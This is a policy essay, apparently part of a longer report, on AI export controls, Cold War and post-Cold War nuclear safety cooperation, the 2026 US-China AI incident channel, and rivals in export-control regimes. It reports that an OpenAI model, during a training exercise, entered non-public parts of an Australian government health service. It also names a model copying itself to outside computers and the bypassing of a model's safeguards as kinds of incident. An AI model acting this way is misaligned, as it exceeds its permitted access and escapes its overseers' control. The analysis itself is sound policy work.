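Supporters of controls can argue that some safety knowledge should be restricted because it also makes models more powerful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that people prefer. Developers use this method to make models safer, but it also improves their performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in evaluations, but it also greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now include it in their models' standing instructions. A test for a dangerous capability can also help a rival that wants to develop it, because the rival can use the scores to measure its progress.

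These examples show that safety and capability overlap, but they are weaker evidence that export controls would help. Researchers published both techniques, so anyone could use them lawfully. To keep such methods from a rival, a government would have to restrict publication, which would also keep them from its own universities and allies. Much of the existing exchange of safety knowledge depends on the freedom to publish. Bucknall and colleagues report that China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017.

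DeepSeek's R1 model, which the Chinese company released in January 2025, provides evidence both for and against restricting the sharing of methods. Gomes notes that DeepSeek claimed to rival leading models at a fraction of the cost, despite severe restrictions on its access to chips. If good methods can make up for scarce hardware, then they are worth protecting. But R1's success also suggests that a capable rival can develop or find many of them without help. It doesn't show how much DeepSeek benefited from safety research.

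Export controls are easiest to justify for unpublished techniques that bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and for test material on weapons. Few people have this knowledge, so secrecy can still delay its spread, and its misuse could cause serious harm. Controls are much harder to justify for a report of a fault in the recipient's own product. If American testers find a way around the safeguards of a Chinese model, telling its developer would help protect everyone who uses the model and would reveal little about American technology.

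## Safety cooperation between rivals outside the coalitions

In December 1962, soon after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, told a University of Michigan conference about a new kind of lock on American nuclear weapons. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to learn about the locks because a Soviet warhead that a disobedient officer could fire endangered Americans too. CoCom's embargo was already in force, and for the next three decades the United States kept technology from the Soviet Union through CoCom while working with it on nuclear safety outside the coalition.

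### Sharing the idea of a lock

The device McNaughton described, a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so a soldier who steals or seizes the weapon can't set it off. Members of Congress had seen the need for it in 1960, when they toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a lone American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces there.

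McNaughton explained what the locks were for but disclosed no codes, wiring or warhead designs. American and Soviet scientists also discussed controlling nuclear weapons at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings that began in 1957. A Soviet engineer who learned the idea could design a lock for Soviet weapons without seeing an American one, so nobody had to export anything on CoCom's lists.

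The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks. It is unclear how much American hints contributed, since Soviet leaders had their own reasons to worry about who could fire their weapons. One argument against such help is that a government with reliable locks can hand warheads to more units and keep them at higher readiness, which may make its arsenal more threatening as well as safer. But the Soviet Union was going to deploy its weapons anyway, and the United States had more to fear from them if they were unlocked.

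The two governments also agreed on how and when to warn each other. An annex to the hotline agreement of June 1963 specified teleprinters at both ends and a cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. In 1971 each side agreed to report immediately any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Each would also report unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems if they could create such a risk, and announce in advance any missile launch beyond its territory in the other's direction.

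### Why some transfers worked and others failed

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares American efforts to share this kind of technology with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, China and Russia after the Cold War, and Pakistan around the turn of the century. Friendly relations don't explain the results well. The Soviet Union learned about the locks at one of the worst moments of the Cold War, while Pakistan, an American partner after the attacks of September 2001, never received American lock technology.

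Ding's explanation is based on how complicated the technology is. In 1962 a lock was a fairly simple addition to a weapon, and most of its value lay in the idea. By the 1990s American engineers were building locks deep inside the warhead, so explaining them usefully would have revealed something about the warhead. Sharing them would also have required tacit knowledge, which engineers acquire by working together and can't fully write down. Ding finds that complicated safety technology passes between states only when their specialists have the ties and the trust to work closely on sensitive subjects.

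From 1994 to 2005, scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories built up trust by working together on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on ways to verify disarmament. They agreed on security guidelines beforehand and shared procedures and general techniques instead of designs.

American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange in 1994, and in 1998 they demonstrated equipment in Beijing for guarding and tracking nuclear material. The laboratories knew each other less well and had few defenders in Washington. In 1999 a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs and cast suspicion on contacts between the laboratories. The exchange ended that year, before the Americans had given any detailed help with locks.

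In Pakistan the obstacles were partly legal. The NPT counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so American officials feared that helping with its warheads would break the treaty. Pakistani officers suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon. The United States instead spent roughly $100 million on training and on security equipment that was not built into the weapons.

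Four cases are too few to separate all the possible causes. Russia in the 1990s had many scientific contacts, but it was also short of money and no longer under embargo, since CoCom closed in the year the laboratory exchange began. Ding's argument about complexity is still useful for AI. A common form for reporting AI incidents resembles the 1962 lock, because a rival can adopt it after reading a description. Teaching a rival's engineers to find the hidden weaknesses of a frontier model is more like explaining a modern warhead lock.

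### Chernobyl and the plant operators

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing in public until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By the end of September, governments had negotiated a convention at the IAEA on early notification of nuclear accidents. It requires a state to warn others when an accident causes, or is likely to cause, a release of radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another country's safety, and to give the time, place and nature of the accident. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined.

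A warning helps neighbours protect themselves, but other operators need to know what went wrong to avoid the same accident, and the Soviet account of Chernobyl was incomplete. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet specialists surprised Western listeners with their openness but blamed mainly the plant's staff. In 1992 the IAEA's safety advisers revised their own report to give much more weight to the reactor's design. Inserting the control rods, which should have shut the reactor down, could briefly increase its power. Engineers had seen this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but the crew at Chernobyl did not know how dangerous it was.

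Nuclear plant operators, both companies and state bodies, responded by setting up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Walter Marshall, who ran Britain's state electricity generator, led the effort, and operators from both blocs adopted the charter in Moscow in May 1989, almost five years before CoCom ended. WANO opened regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London. Governments are not members, so Soviet and American plant managers could exchange information without their foreign ministries first reaching an agreement.

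WANO's main tool is the peer review, in which experienced staff from other operators spend two or three weeks at a plant. They watch shift changes, follow maintenance crews, read records and interview people at every level. They compare what they find with written performance objectives, then tell the plant's managers what it does well and what it should improve. The report stays confidential, and a smaller team usually returns about two years later to see what has changed. Between reviews, members send one another reports of faults and near misses, so a warning like the one from Ignalina should now reach the operators of every similar reactor.

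WANO's reviews are effective because the reviewers know the work. A control-room supervisor can hide a bad habit from a diplomat but not easily from another supervisor. Confidentiality encourages candour, because managers can admit mistakes without reading about them in a newspaper. But it also keeps the public and other governments from judging whether a plant is safe. WANO also can't order anyone to act. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Afterwards, WANO made its reviews more frequent and extended them to subjects such as preparation for severe accidents.

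WANO does better than any of the coalitions on the four tests for a safety vehicle. Its members examine their own conduct, exchange safety knowledge and check one another, and operators from rival states belonged from the start. It does not restrict trade. It formed easily partly because a reactor operator gains little from a competitor's accident. After Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, operators everywhere faced public opposition, stricter regulators and cancelled orders. AI companies have a weaker version of this incentive. A disaster at one laboratory could lead to regulation of all of them, but they also compete for the same customers, and a method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable.

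### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

Governments later made their own commitments in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. They adopted it in June 1994, less than three months after CoCom closed, and it came into force in October 1996. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must license its plants, plan for emergencies, review the safety of older reactors and keep its regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. If a party can't bring an unsafe plant up to standard, it should shut the plant down as soon as practically possible.

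Every party to the convention writes a report on its own plants about every three years and sends it to the others, who reply with written questions. The parties then meet in groups in Vienna, where each regulator has to present its report and answer questions from its peers. The convention has no inspectors or penalties. The United States, Russia and China all take part. The negotiators chose general principles over detailed technical standards, which made it easier for countries with old Soviet reactors to join but left each state much freedom to decide what was safe enough. In 2015 the parties failed to agree on a Swiss amendment to tighten the rules for preventing and limiting large releases of radioactive material, and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

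The convention is a safety norm in the full sense, but it is weaker evidence than WANO that such a norm can coexist with an embargo, because the embargo had just ended. Both the convention and WANO were responses to a disaster, and there has been no AI accident on that scale.

### How the US-China AI channel came about

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Chinese side complained about American chip controls. There was no second round before Joe Biden left office, but that November he and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The chip controls had been in force for two years by then.

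The current channel grew out of trade negotiations. On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) includes one sentence about AI in its account of their economic talks. China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first under the two countries' trade-consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

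Bessent used the meeting to propose an alert system. It would let each country flag AI incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The discussions did not cover export controls on chips, and Beijing did not initially say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

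Within a week it had accepted the principle. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical except that Beijing calls the technology AI and Washington calls it "super intelligence". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes a White House fact sheet in which both leaders agree to use the American term. The Trump administration uses that term to mean AI, so the San Francisco Declaration's working group on "super intelligence" probably covers AI in general, not only machines far beyond human ability.

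China and the United States also agreed in September to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI system that caused a military incident could therefore fall under either arrangement.

### What each government has confirmed

Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He was describing his hopes for the planned Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report, also quotes his warning to "harbor no illusions" about the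 two countries' differences.

The leaders met for about an hour on 19 November. Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, gives the Chinese account of the meeting. Most of what the public knows about the American side comes from interviews with Trump and Bessent.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Agreed in September, next exchange "by November" | Agreed in September, next exchange "in November" |
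| Channel for incidents | Agreed in September | Agreed in September |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of practices | Not in the September summary or the Shenzhen readout |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump said both leaders favoured them | Not in the Shenzhen readout |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent said the leaders agreed on this | Xi said AI must always remain under human control; no mention of military use |

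Only the dialogue and the incident channel have the written support of both governments. In the Chinese readout, Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks, and Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. The only joint decision in the readout is to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship.

Trump described the guardrails in an interview with NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders thought it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails but did not discuss what those would be. Until the guardrails are defined, neither country has anything to comply with.

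The military understanding is more specific, but Bessent described it in two ways. On 20 November he told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Only the broader wording would clearly cover a drone that picks its own target in a skirmish. A week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Biden and Xi's 2024 statement was narrower than either version, but both governments had put it in writing.

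### Who answers, and what counts as an incident

Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the channel, but neither government has said who will operate it. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about staffing, the kind of incident that requires a warning, or what either side should do after receiving one. Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting did not provide these details either. Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described the system on 3 October as something Washington was going to propose, which suggests that the September announcement was only an agreement in principle.

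Staffing matters because a channel can go unanswered. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart. The 1963 hotline was staffed at both ends around the clock. An AI channel would also need people who could understand a technical warning, and a finance ministry probably has few of them.

The missing definition is a bigger problem. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. A recent case shows how hard it would be to set such criteria. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics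 service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the computers had been in Beijing, the Chinese government would have seen an American company's software break into a state system. Under the original American proposal, Washington might have decided that the intrusion did not threaten national security and sent no warning. The September text, which refers only to incidents, could require a warning.

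A definition of an AI incident should be relatively easy to agree on, since Bucknall and colleagues rated such protocols as the safest work for rivals to share. The Soviet-American agreement of 1971 and the nuclear accident convention of 1986 each defined the events they covered in a few lines. AI incidents have no common physical sign comparable to the detonation or cloud of radioactive material that can mark a nuclear accident. Negotiators would therefore probably have to list kinds of event, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or attacking infrastructure in the other country.

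Even with a definition, a government can only pass on what it knows. In the United States, testing before release is largely voluntary, and a laboratory that discovers a problem may have no duty to tell anyone in time for a warning. BigGo Finance reports that on the day he met Xi, Trump said he opposed and would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress super intelligence. Two governments can run the incident channel without regulating anyone, but it would be weaker because Washington would depend on companies to report problems voluntarily. Bessent can also share testing methods with Beijing, but without a legal requirement he can't promise that every American developer uses them.

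It isn't publicly known whether the dialogue planned for November took place. By 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so officials may have counted their conversations there as the promised exchange. But the Chinese readout of the summit does not mention a session, and Bessent did not describe one in the interview the next day that Reuters reported.

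The two governments also want different outcomes from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Three days after the White House announcement, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson welcomed exchanges with Washington but wanted the United Nations to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for joint work on "globally applicable rules and standards". An alert channel can survive this disagreement because neither side has to accept the other's plan to send a warning, but a shared safety norm probably could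 not. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could hold back even those.

### Whether the controls brought China to the table

One conclusion from this history is that safety cooperation doesn't need a technology-control coalition. McNaughton's speech, the hotline and WANO were unconnected to CoCom, and the Soviet Union got no embargo relief for taking part in any of them. The American and Chinese negotiators likewise left chip controls out of their AI talks. If rivals can cooperate on safety whenever both are frightened enough, the coalition adds nothing and may do harm by making the rivals' specialists suspicious of one another.

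Supporters of the controls can reply that a formally separate channel may still exist because of pressure. China wants something from the United States and may be discussing AI partly to get it. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) judged after the May summit that Beijing was trying to forestall new tariffs and export controls. The officials who discussed AI in September were trade negotiators working under a trade mechanism. On this view, the chip controls let the United States offer talks from a position of strength and gave China more reason to listen.

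The order of events gives only weak support to this argument. Washington relaxed its rules on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China in December 2025 and January 2026, before the summits that produced the AI channel. The San Francisco Declaration and the chip curbs of November 2026 came too late to explain an agreement reached in September. Earlier pressure may still have mattered, because the core chip controls date from 2022. But the United States proposed the alert system. If the controls had forced China to bargain, we might expect Beijing to have offered safety cooperation and asked for chips in return. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were building their own supply, which suggests that access to American chips gives Washington less leverage than it did.

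China also has its own reasons to talk. It was calling for international AI governance before Pax Silica existed, and talking with Washington as an equal has diplomatic value in itself. Fear may explain the talks better than pressure or prestige does. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the September agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter AI regulation from prominent people in technology and politics. Similarly, the nuclear hotline was set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and WANO after Chernobyl.

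China has sometimes used safety talks as leverage, which also weakens the case that coalitions are irrelevant. In July 2024 it suspended talks with the United States on arms control and non-proliferation to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. If Beijing treats such talks as a favour it can withdraw, chip restrictions could well affect whether they continue, for better or worse. A separate channel protects safety work from trade disputes only as long as both governments choose to keep the two apart.

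The negotiating record would be the best evidence on whether pressure mattered. If Chinese officials asked for licences or the removal of companies from the Entity List in exchange for accepting the alert system, the controls had bargaining value. If they never raised the subject, or if China's technical agencies had been asking for such a channel all along, the case that pressure mattered would be much weaker. It also matters who kept chips out of the September talks. If the United States refused to discuss them, that would suggest China had wanted a trade, but if China preferred separate talks, that would suggest it valued the channel for its own sake.

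China's behaviour after the curbs of November 2026 offers another test. Ng reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If Beijing names its operators, agrees on a definition of an incident and sends technical staff to the dialogue despite the new restrictions, it probably has its own interest in the channel. If it stalls until Washington loosens the rules, the controls do affect the safety work, but by holding it back. Progress soon after a tightening could reflect either China's own interest or the controls, so a single round of talks can't settle the question.

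A comparison with other countries would help more. Many governments that worry about AI accidents impose no chip controls of their own on China. If Beijing offers them the same warnings and exchange of testing methods as it offers the United States, American pressure can't be the reason for those offers. If it offers them less, the controls are one possible explanation, but so is the fact that the United States builds most of the models China has reason to fear.

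## What happened when rivals were admitted to control regimes

The US-China incident channel lies outside every technology-control coalition, but a rival can also join a coalition, accept its rules and share in its decisions. Governments have tried four ways of including rivals since 1975. The Soviet Union helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China joined it after changing its export policy. Russia entered the Wassenaar Arrangement when CoCom's members gave up their embargo. China also promised to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime's guidelines but never became a member.

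### The Soviet Union as a founder

The Soviet Union was one of the seven nuclear suppliers that met in London in 1975. The group had not yet written its guidelines, so the Soviet Union had no membership criteria to meet, but it had to attach the same conditions to its sales as the other six. In return, it had a say in the wording and some assurance that Western suppliers would not undercut it. This mattered to Moscow because West Germany had just agreed to sell uranium enrichment and spent-fuel reprocessing plants to Brazil.

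Membership probably changed Soviet exports very little. The Soviet Union had helped China's bomb programme in the 1950s, regretted it, and become cautious well before 1975. It usually required allies that bought its reactors to send back the spent fuel, which contains plutonium.

Russia later made broad use of exceptions to the rules it had helped write, as when it shipped fuel to Tarapur, India, in 2001. It also treated its sale of two large reactors to the country as exempt from the 1992 safeguards condition because of a 1988 agreement, although the two governments revised the deal in 1998 and Washington objected.

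### From CoCom to Wassenaar

After the Soviet Union broke up, CoCom's members first talked to their former targets through the CoCom Cooperation Forum, which they opened in November 1992. It offered Russia and other new states help with export controls and the prospect of easier access to Western technology. In *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, Lipson (1999) sees the forum as a forerunner of the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for working with former enemies.

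The forum did not end the embargo, and President Boris Yeltsin complained about CoCom to President Bill Clinton in April 1993. Davis (1994) told the US Senate that Yeltsin thought CoCom was harming reform and preventing a partnership with the West, in *Export Controls and Non-proliferation Regimes in the Post-Cold War World*. Davis, the State Department official in charge of the subject, wanted to keep the shared lists and licensing standards that CoCom's members had developed, but direct them at arms build-ups in countries such as Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

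The members planned to have a successor ready when CoCom closed in March 1994, but it took them more than two years longer. Some people called the gap "NoCom". The main obstacle was Russia's contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. In December 1994 the United States reportedly pressed the others to start without Russia. According to Lipson, European governments refused because they thought the new body would be neither effective nor legitimate without Russia. They and Japan were ready to admit Russia first and settle the Iranian sales later.

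The two sides compromised by having Russia promise, before it joined, to end its arms sales to Iran. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed a confidential agreement on 30 June 1995, according to the Clinton Library's *Russian American Aide Memoire*. The Arms Control Association's *Congress Levies Accusations on Gore-Chernomyrdin Deal* reports that Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would finish delivering existing orders by the end of 1999. Russia gave Washington a list of those orders so that Russia could not add to them later. In exchange, the United States supported Russia's entry as a founding member and assured Russia that it would not impose sanctions over the listed sales.

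Russia also stopped being a target once it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement. Members report to one another only on exports to non-members, so they don't report their sales to Russia. But they were not obliged to sell it anything. Davis (1996), in *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, stressed that members would still require licences for trade among themselves.

Russia joined the talks to set up the Wassenaar Arrangement in September 1995, less than six months before they were scheduled to end. The first plenary meeting, in April 1996, broke down over the rule on undercutting, which is when one member licenses a sale almost identical to one that another member has refused. The other delegations wanted Russia to notify the refusing country when it issued the licence, while Russia preferred to wait until it had completed the sale. Lipson cites a report that Moscow wanted to use other countries' refusals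 as sales leads. Russia gave way in July, and the arrangement had 33 founding members, according to its own chronology.

The final rule gives a government up to 60 days after issuing such a licence to notify the member that refused. No member has the veto over sales that every CoCom member had. Western governments also resisted a stronger arrangement, although critics often blame Russia for this weakness. France and Germany opposed naming Iran and Iraq as forbidden destinations. Davis admitted that only the United States had wanted members to announce transfers in advance.

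### Whether Russia kept its promise on Iran

Russia partly kept its promise for five years. A Congressional Research Service report estimated that Russia agreed to about $200 million in new arms sales to Iran between 1996 and 1999. Russia also missed the 1999 deadline for filling old orders, and Iran began receiving five transport helicopters that were reportedly not on the list. But the State Department knew of no new contracts for advanced weapons. Anthony Cordesman, a defence analyst who had advised a Republican senator, said the violations were minor and had little military significance.

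In November 2000 Russia announced it would withdraw from the agreement. *Russia to Bow Out of 1995 Deal Banning Arms Trade With Iran* (Boese, 2000) reports that Moscow blamed publicity about the deal during the US election campaign, an explanation an American official called a "pretext". The State Department still thought the agreement had limited the number and quality of weapons reaching Iran. In 2005 Russia agreed to sell Iran air-defence missiles for about $700 million, and it remained a full member of Wassenaar.

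Missile exports followed a similar course. In 1993 Russia gave in to American pressure and withheld the technology to make cryogenic rocket engines from India, though it still sold India finished engines. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995. Three years later, the United States penalised seven Russian organisations over suspected help to Iran's missile programme. The Russian government had changed its policy but could not or would not control everyone in its arms industry.

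Lipson hoped that regular contact among licensing officials would gradually teach former targets of the controls the norms of non-proliferation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, is discouraging evidence, since Russian officials had by then attended meetings for a quarter of a century. Contact may have improved Russian licensing in ways outsiders can't see, but it did not keep the government's aims in line with those of the other members.

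### China and the nuclear suppliers

China changed much of its nuclear export policy before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, a part used in uranium centrifuges, for a laboratory closed to inspectors. After American protests, China promised in May 1996 not to help uninspected facilities. The next year it issued nuclear export regulations and told the United States it would start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran.

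When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2004, it had to accept the full-scope safeguards condition, which Pakistan did not meet. China had already agreed to build two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan, and the group let it honour that commitment. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011) cites people present when China joined, who recalled that Beijing listed the goods it still owed Pakistan and said it did not intend to sell any more power reactors after those two. In return, China gained a vote on the rules and on new members, and recognition as a responsible supplier.

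In 2010 Hibbs found two more Chashma reactors listed on a Chinese company's display panel at a trade exhibition in Beijing. The US State Department said the sale would need a specific exemption approved by consensus, according to The Express Tribune's *Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG* (2010). China never obtained one, and argued that the new reactors came under a 2003 contract with Pakistan. The Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms* quotes the Arms Control Association's reply that other members widely understood the exemption for that contract to cover only the first two reactors. Patil, an Indian analyst, notes that a senior Chinese official later reportedly confirmed China's involvement in six Pakistani power projects.

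The other members did not agree on a response. Some asked China for an explanation at the 2010 plenary and got vague assurances that its exports would follow the guidelines. Their position was weak because they had exempted India two years earlier. China had accepted that exemption while telling the group that it favoured "non-discrimination", and Pakistan wanted the same treatment as India. Hibbs and two colleagues proposed that the group set criteria that any country without full-scope safeguards could meet. This would at least have replaced two special cases with a rule.

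China's record as a member is therefore mixed. India TV's *China violates NPT consensus, supplies nuclear reactors to Pakistan* describes the buyer as a country outside IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan does allow inspectors to visit the power reactors that China supplied, though not to inspect its whole programme. Selling inspected reactors openly is much less dangerous than selling centrifuge parts to a closed laboratory. But China made most of that improvement before it joined the group, and after joining it broke the rule it had accepted as a condition of entry.

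### China and the missile regime

In the early 1990s China told the United States that it would follow the missile regime's guidelines, but American officials concluded that it was still sending missile parts to Pakistan. In November 2000 China made a broader promise, quoted by NDTV, not to assist "in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. Washington agreed to waive penalties for past transfers and to resume licensing American satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. In 2002 China published missile export rules with a control list similar to the regime's.

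China applied to join the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2004, but members blocked it because they doubted its export record. SIPRI reports that China's applications to the Australia Group and the Wassenaar Arrangement stalled for the same reason, and that China gradually lost interest. The Arms Control Association later said China had significantly strengthened its export controls, but still gave it a failing grade, partly because it sold missile technology to "countries of concern".

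China is an adherent only in a loose sense. Brockmann and Héau explain in *The multilateral export control regimes* that the missile regime created a formal status for adherents in 2014. This status offers them technical meetings, briefings on list changes and access to the chair. By the end of 2023, only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia had taken it up. China made its promises mostly to Washington, so the regime itself has little standing to question China's exports.

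This arrangement gave members a Chinese control list close to their own without giving China a veto, but left China free to develop its export controls as it chose. Since 2023 China has added critical minerals and related technology to its list, going far beyond the regimes' lists, and has used the controls to respond to American tariffs and to punish Japan for statements about Taiwan. In June 2026 SIPRI suggested reviewing China's three applications, since even small steps towards including China might encourage it to return to the common lists. Full membership would give China a veto in all four regimes. Formal adherence would be a safer first step, if China would accept having no vote.

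### India's entry into three regimes out of four

India joined the MTCR in 2016, Wassenaar in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018. It had aligned its export rules with the regimes' lists, and membership gave it a vote and recognition as a reliable destination for advanced technology. By 2023 it was chairing Wassenaar's plenary. India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, despite repeated US support for its application. That group has admitted no new members since 2013.

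India offered much the same export record to all four regimes. One obvious difference among them is that China belongs only to the nuclear group. India TV reports that China lobbied strongly against India at the group's 2016 meeting in Seoul on the grounds that India had not signed the NPT. China is also Pakistan's main nuclear supplier and India's neighbour and rival.

Politics only partly explains India's difficulty in joining the nuclear group. One factor the group considers is NPT membership, which India lacks, and the other regimes have no equivalent obstacle for India. In 2011, well before China's campaign in Seoul, Hibbs wrote that many members were unwilling to admit India. Countries that aren't rivals also block applicants for political reasons. Italy reportedly held up India's entry into the missile regime in 2015 because India was detaining two Italian marines accused of killing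 fishermen. India joined the next year, soon after the second marine went home.

If an AI coalition admitted members by consensus, one government could likewise keep out a country with safe laboratories over an unrelated dispute.

### The veto after admission

Once a rival joins a regime, it can block new controls, new members, the choice of chair and public statements, and the other members can't remove it without its consent. Before Wassenaar was founded as CoCom's successor, the Heritage Foundation's *Proliferation* proposed letting members expel a state that broke the guidelines or threatened another member's security, but the founders did not adopt such a rule. Russia would have met the second condition when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while it was chairing the Missile Technology Control Regime.

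Since then Russia has used its veto widely. Brockmann and Héau report that it blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. The Dutch trade minister planned to propose controls on chipmaking equipment, but warned that Russia might block those too. By 2023 the missile and nuclear regimes had each gone two years without agreeing on a public statement from their annual meeting. Russia accepted so few candidates for chair that Brazil chaired both regimes for much of that period. Russia also obstructs the admission of new members to Wassenaar, according to a Montenegrin government document cited in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025).

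The regimes still work. In 2023 Wassenaar's members added controls on some equipment for making electronic components, and at the end of 2025 they updated their advice to companies and chose South Korea as the next chair. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the regimes. But they have problems besides Russia. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back their contact with foreign governments.

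The consensus rule obstructed talks on AI weapons in November 2026. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) recounts that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report of a United Nations conference in Geneva. Governments instead agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, without settling whether it would be legally binding. Løvold also blames the United States in the title, a reminder that a country's allies can use a veto against it.

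### Matching controls outside the regime

Wassenaar's members worked around Russia's veto. Their experts discussed proposed controls as usual, and if Russia blocked one, willing governments wrote much the same text into their own laws. In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands and Norway were among those that introduced or updated such controls, mainly on quantum computers and equipment for making advanced chips.

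In September 2024 the United States gave other governments a reason to keep their controls aligned by creating a licence exception for certain listed technologies. An American company can ship a quantum-computer component without applying for a licence if the destination has equivalent controls on that item. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* counts eleven countries that were eligible for at least some of 24 technologies, and says experts see the arrangement as a multilateral regime in all but name.

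The European Union moved more slowly because its common list mostly follows the international regimes, to which its member states belong individually. Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) quotes a promise EU ministers made in May 2024 to look for a way to adopt controls "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia". WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports that the European Commission added many of the blocked items to the common list in September 2025.

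Before that update, a machine that needed an export licence in one EU country might not need one in another, so a company could move it freely to the second country and export it from there. Matching controls leave the same gap internationally whenever one supplier acts late or words its rule differently. They also do not bind Russia or China. Still, Russia's veto has delayed and fragmented the new controls more than it has prevented them. Governments could handle a vetoed AI safety test the same way, by requiring it at home and accepting one another's results.

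### The case for a new regime without Russia

In a 2022 article in the trade journal WorldECR, Kevin Wolf, a former US export-control official, and Emily Weinstein, a researcher at Georgetown University, called for a fifth export-control regime. They argued that the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine had shown what "techno-democracies" could do together. Within months, allied governments had changed their export laws and built working relationships that would normally have taken years. Wolf and Weinstein feared that this cooperation would fade unless governments gave it a permanent structure.

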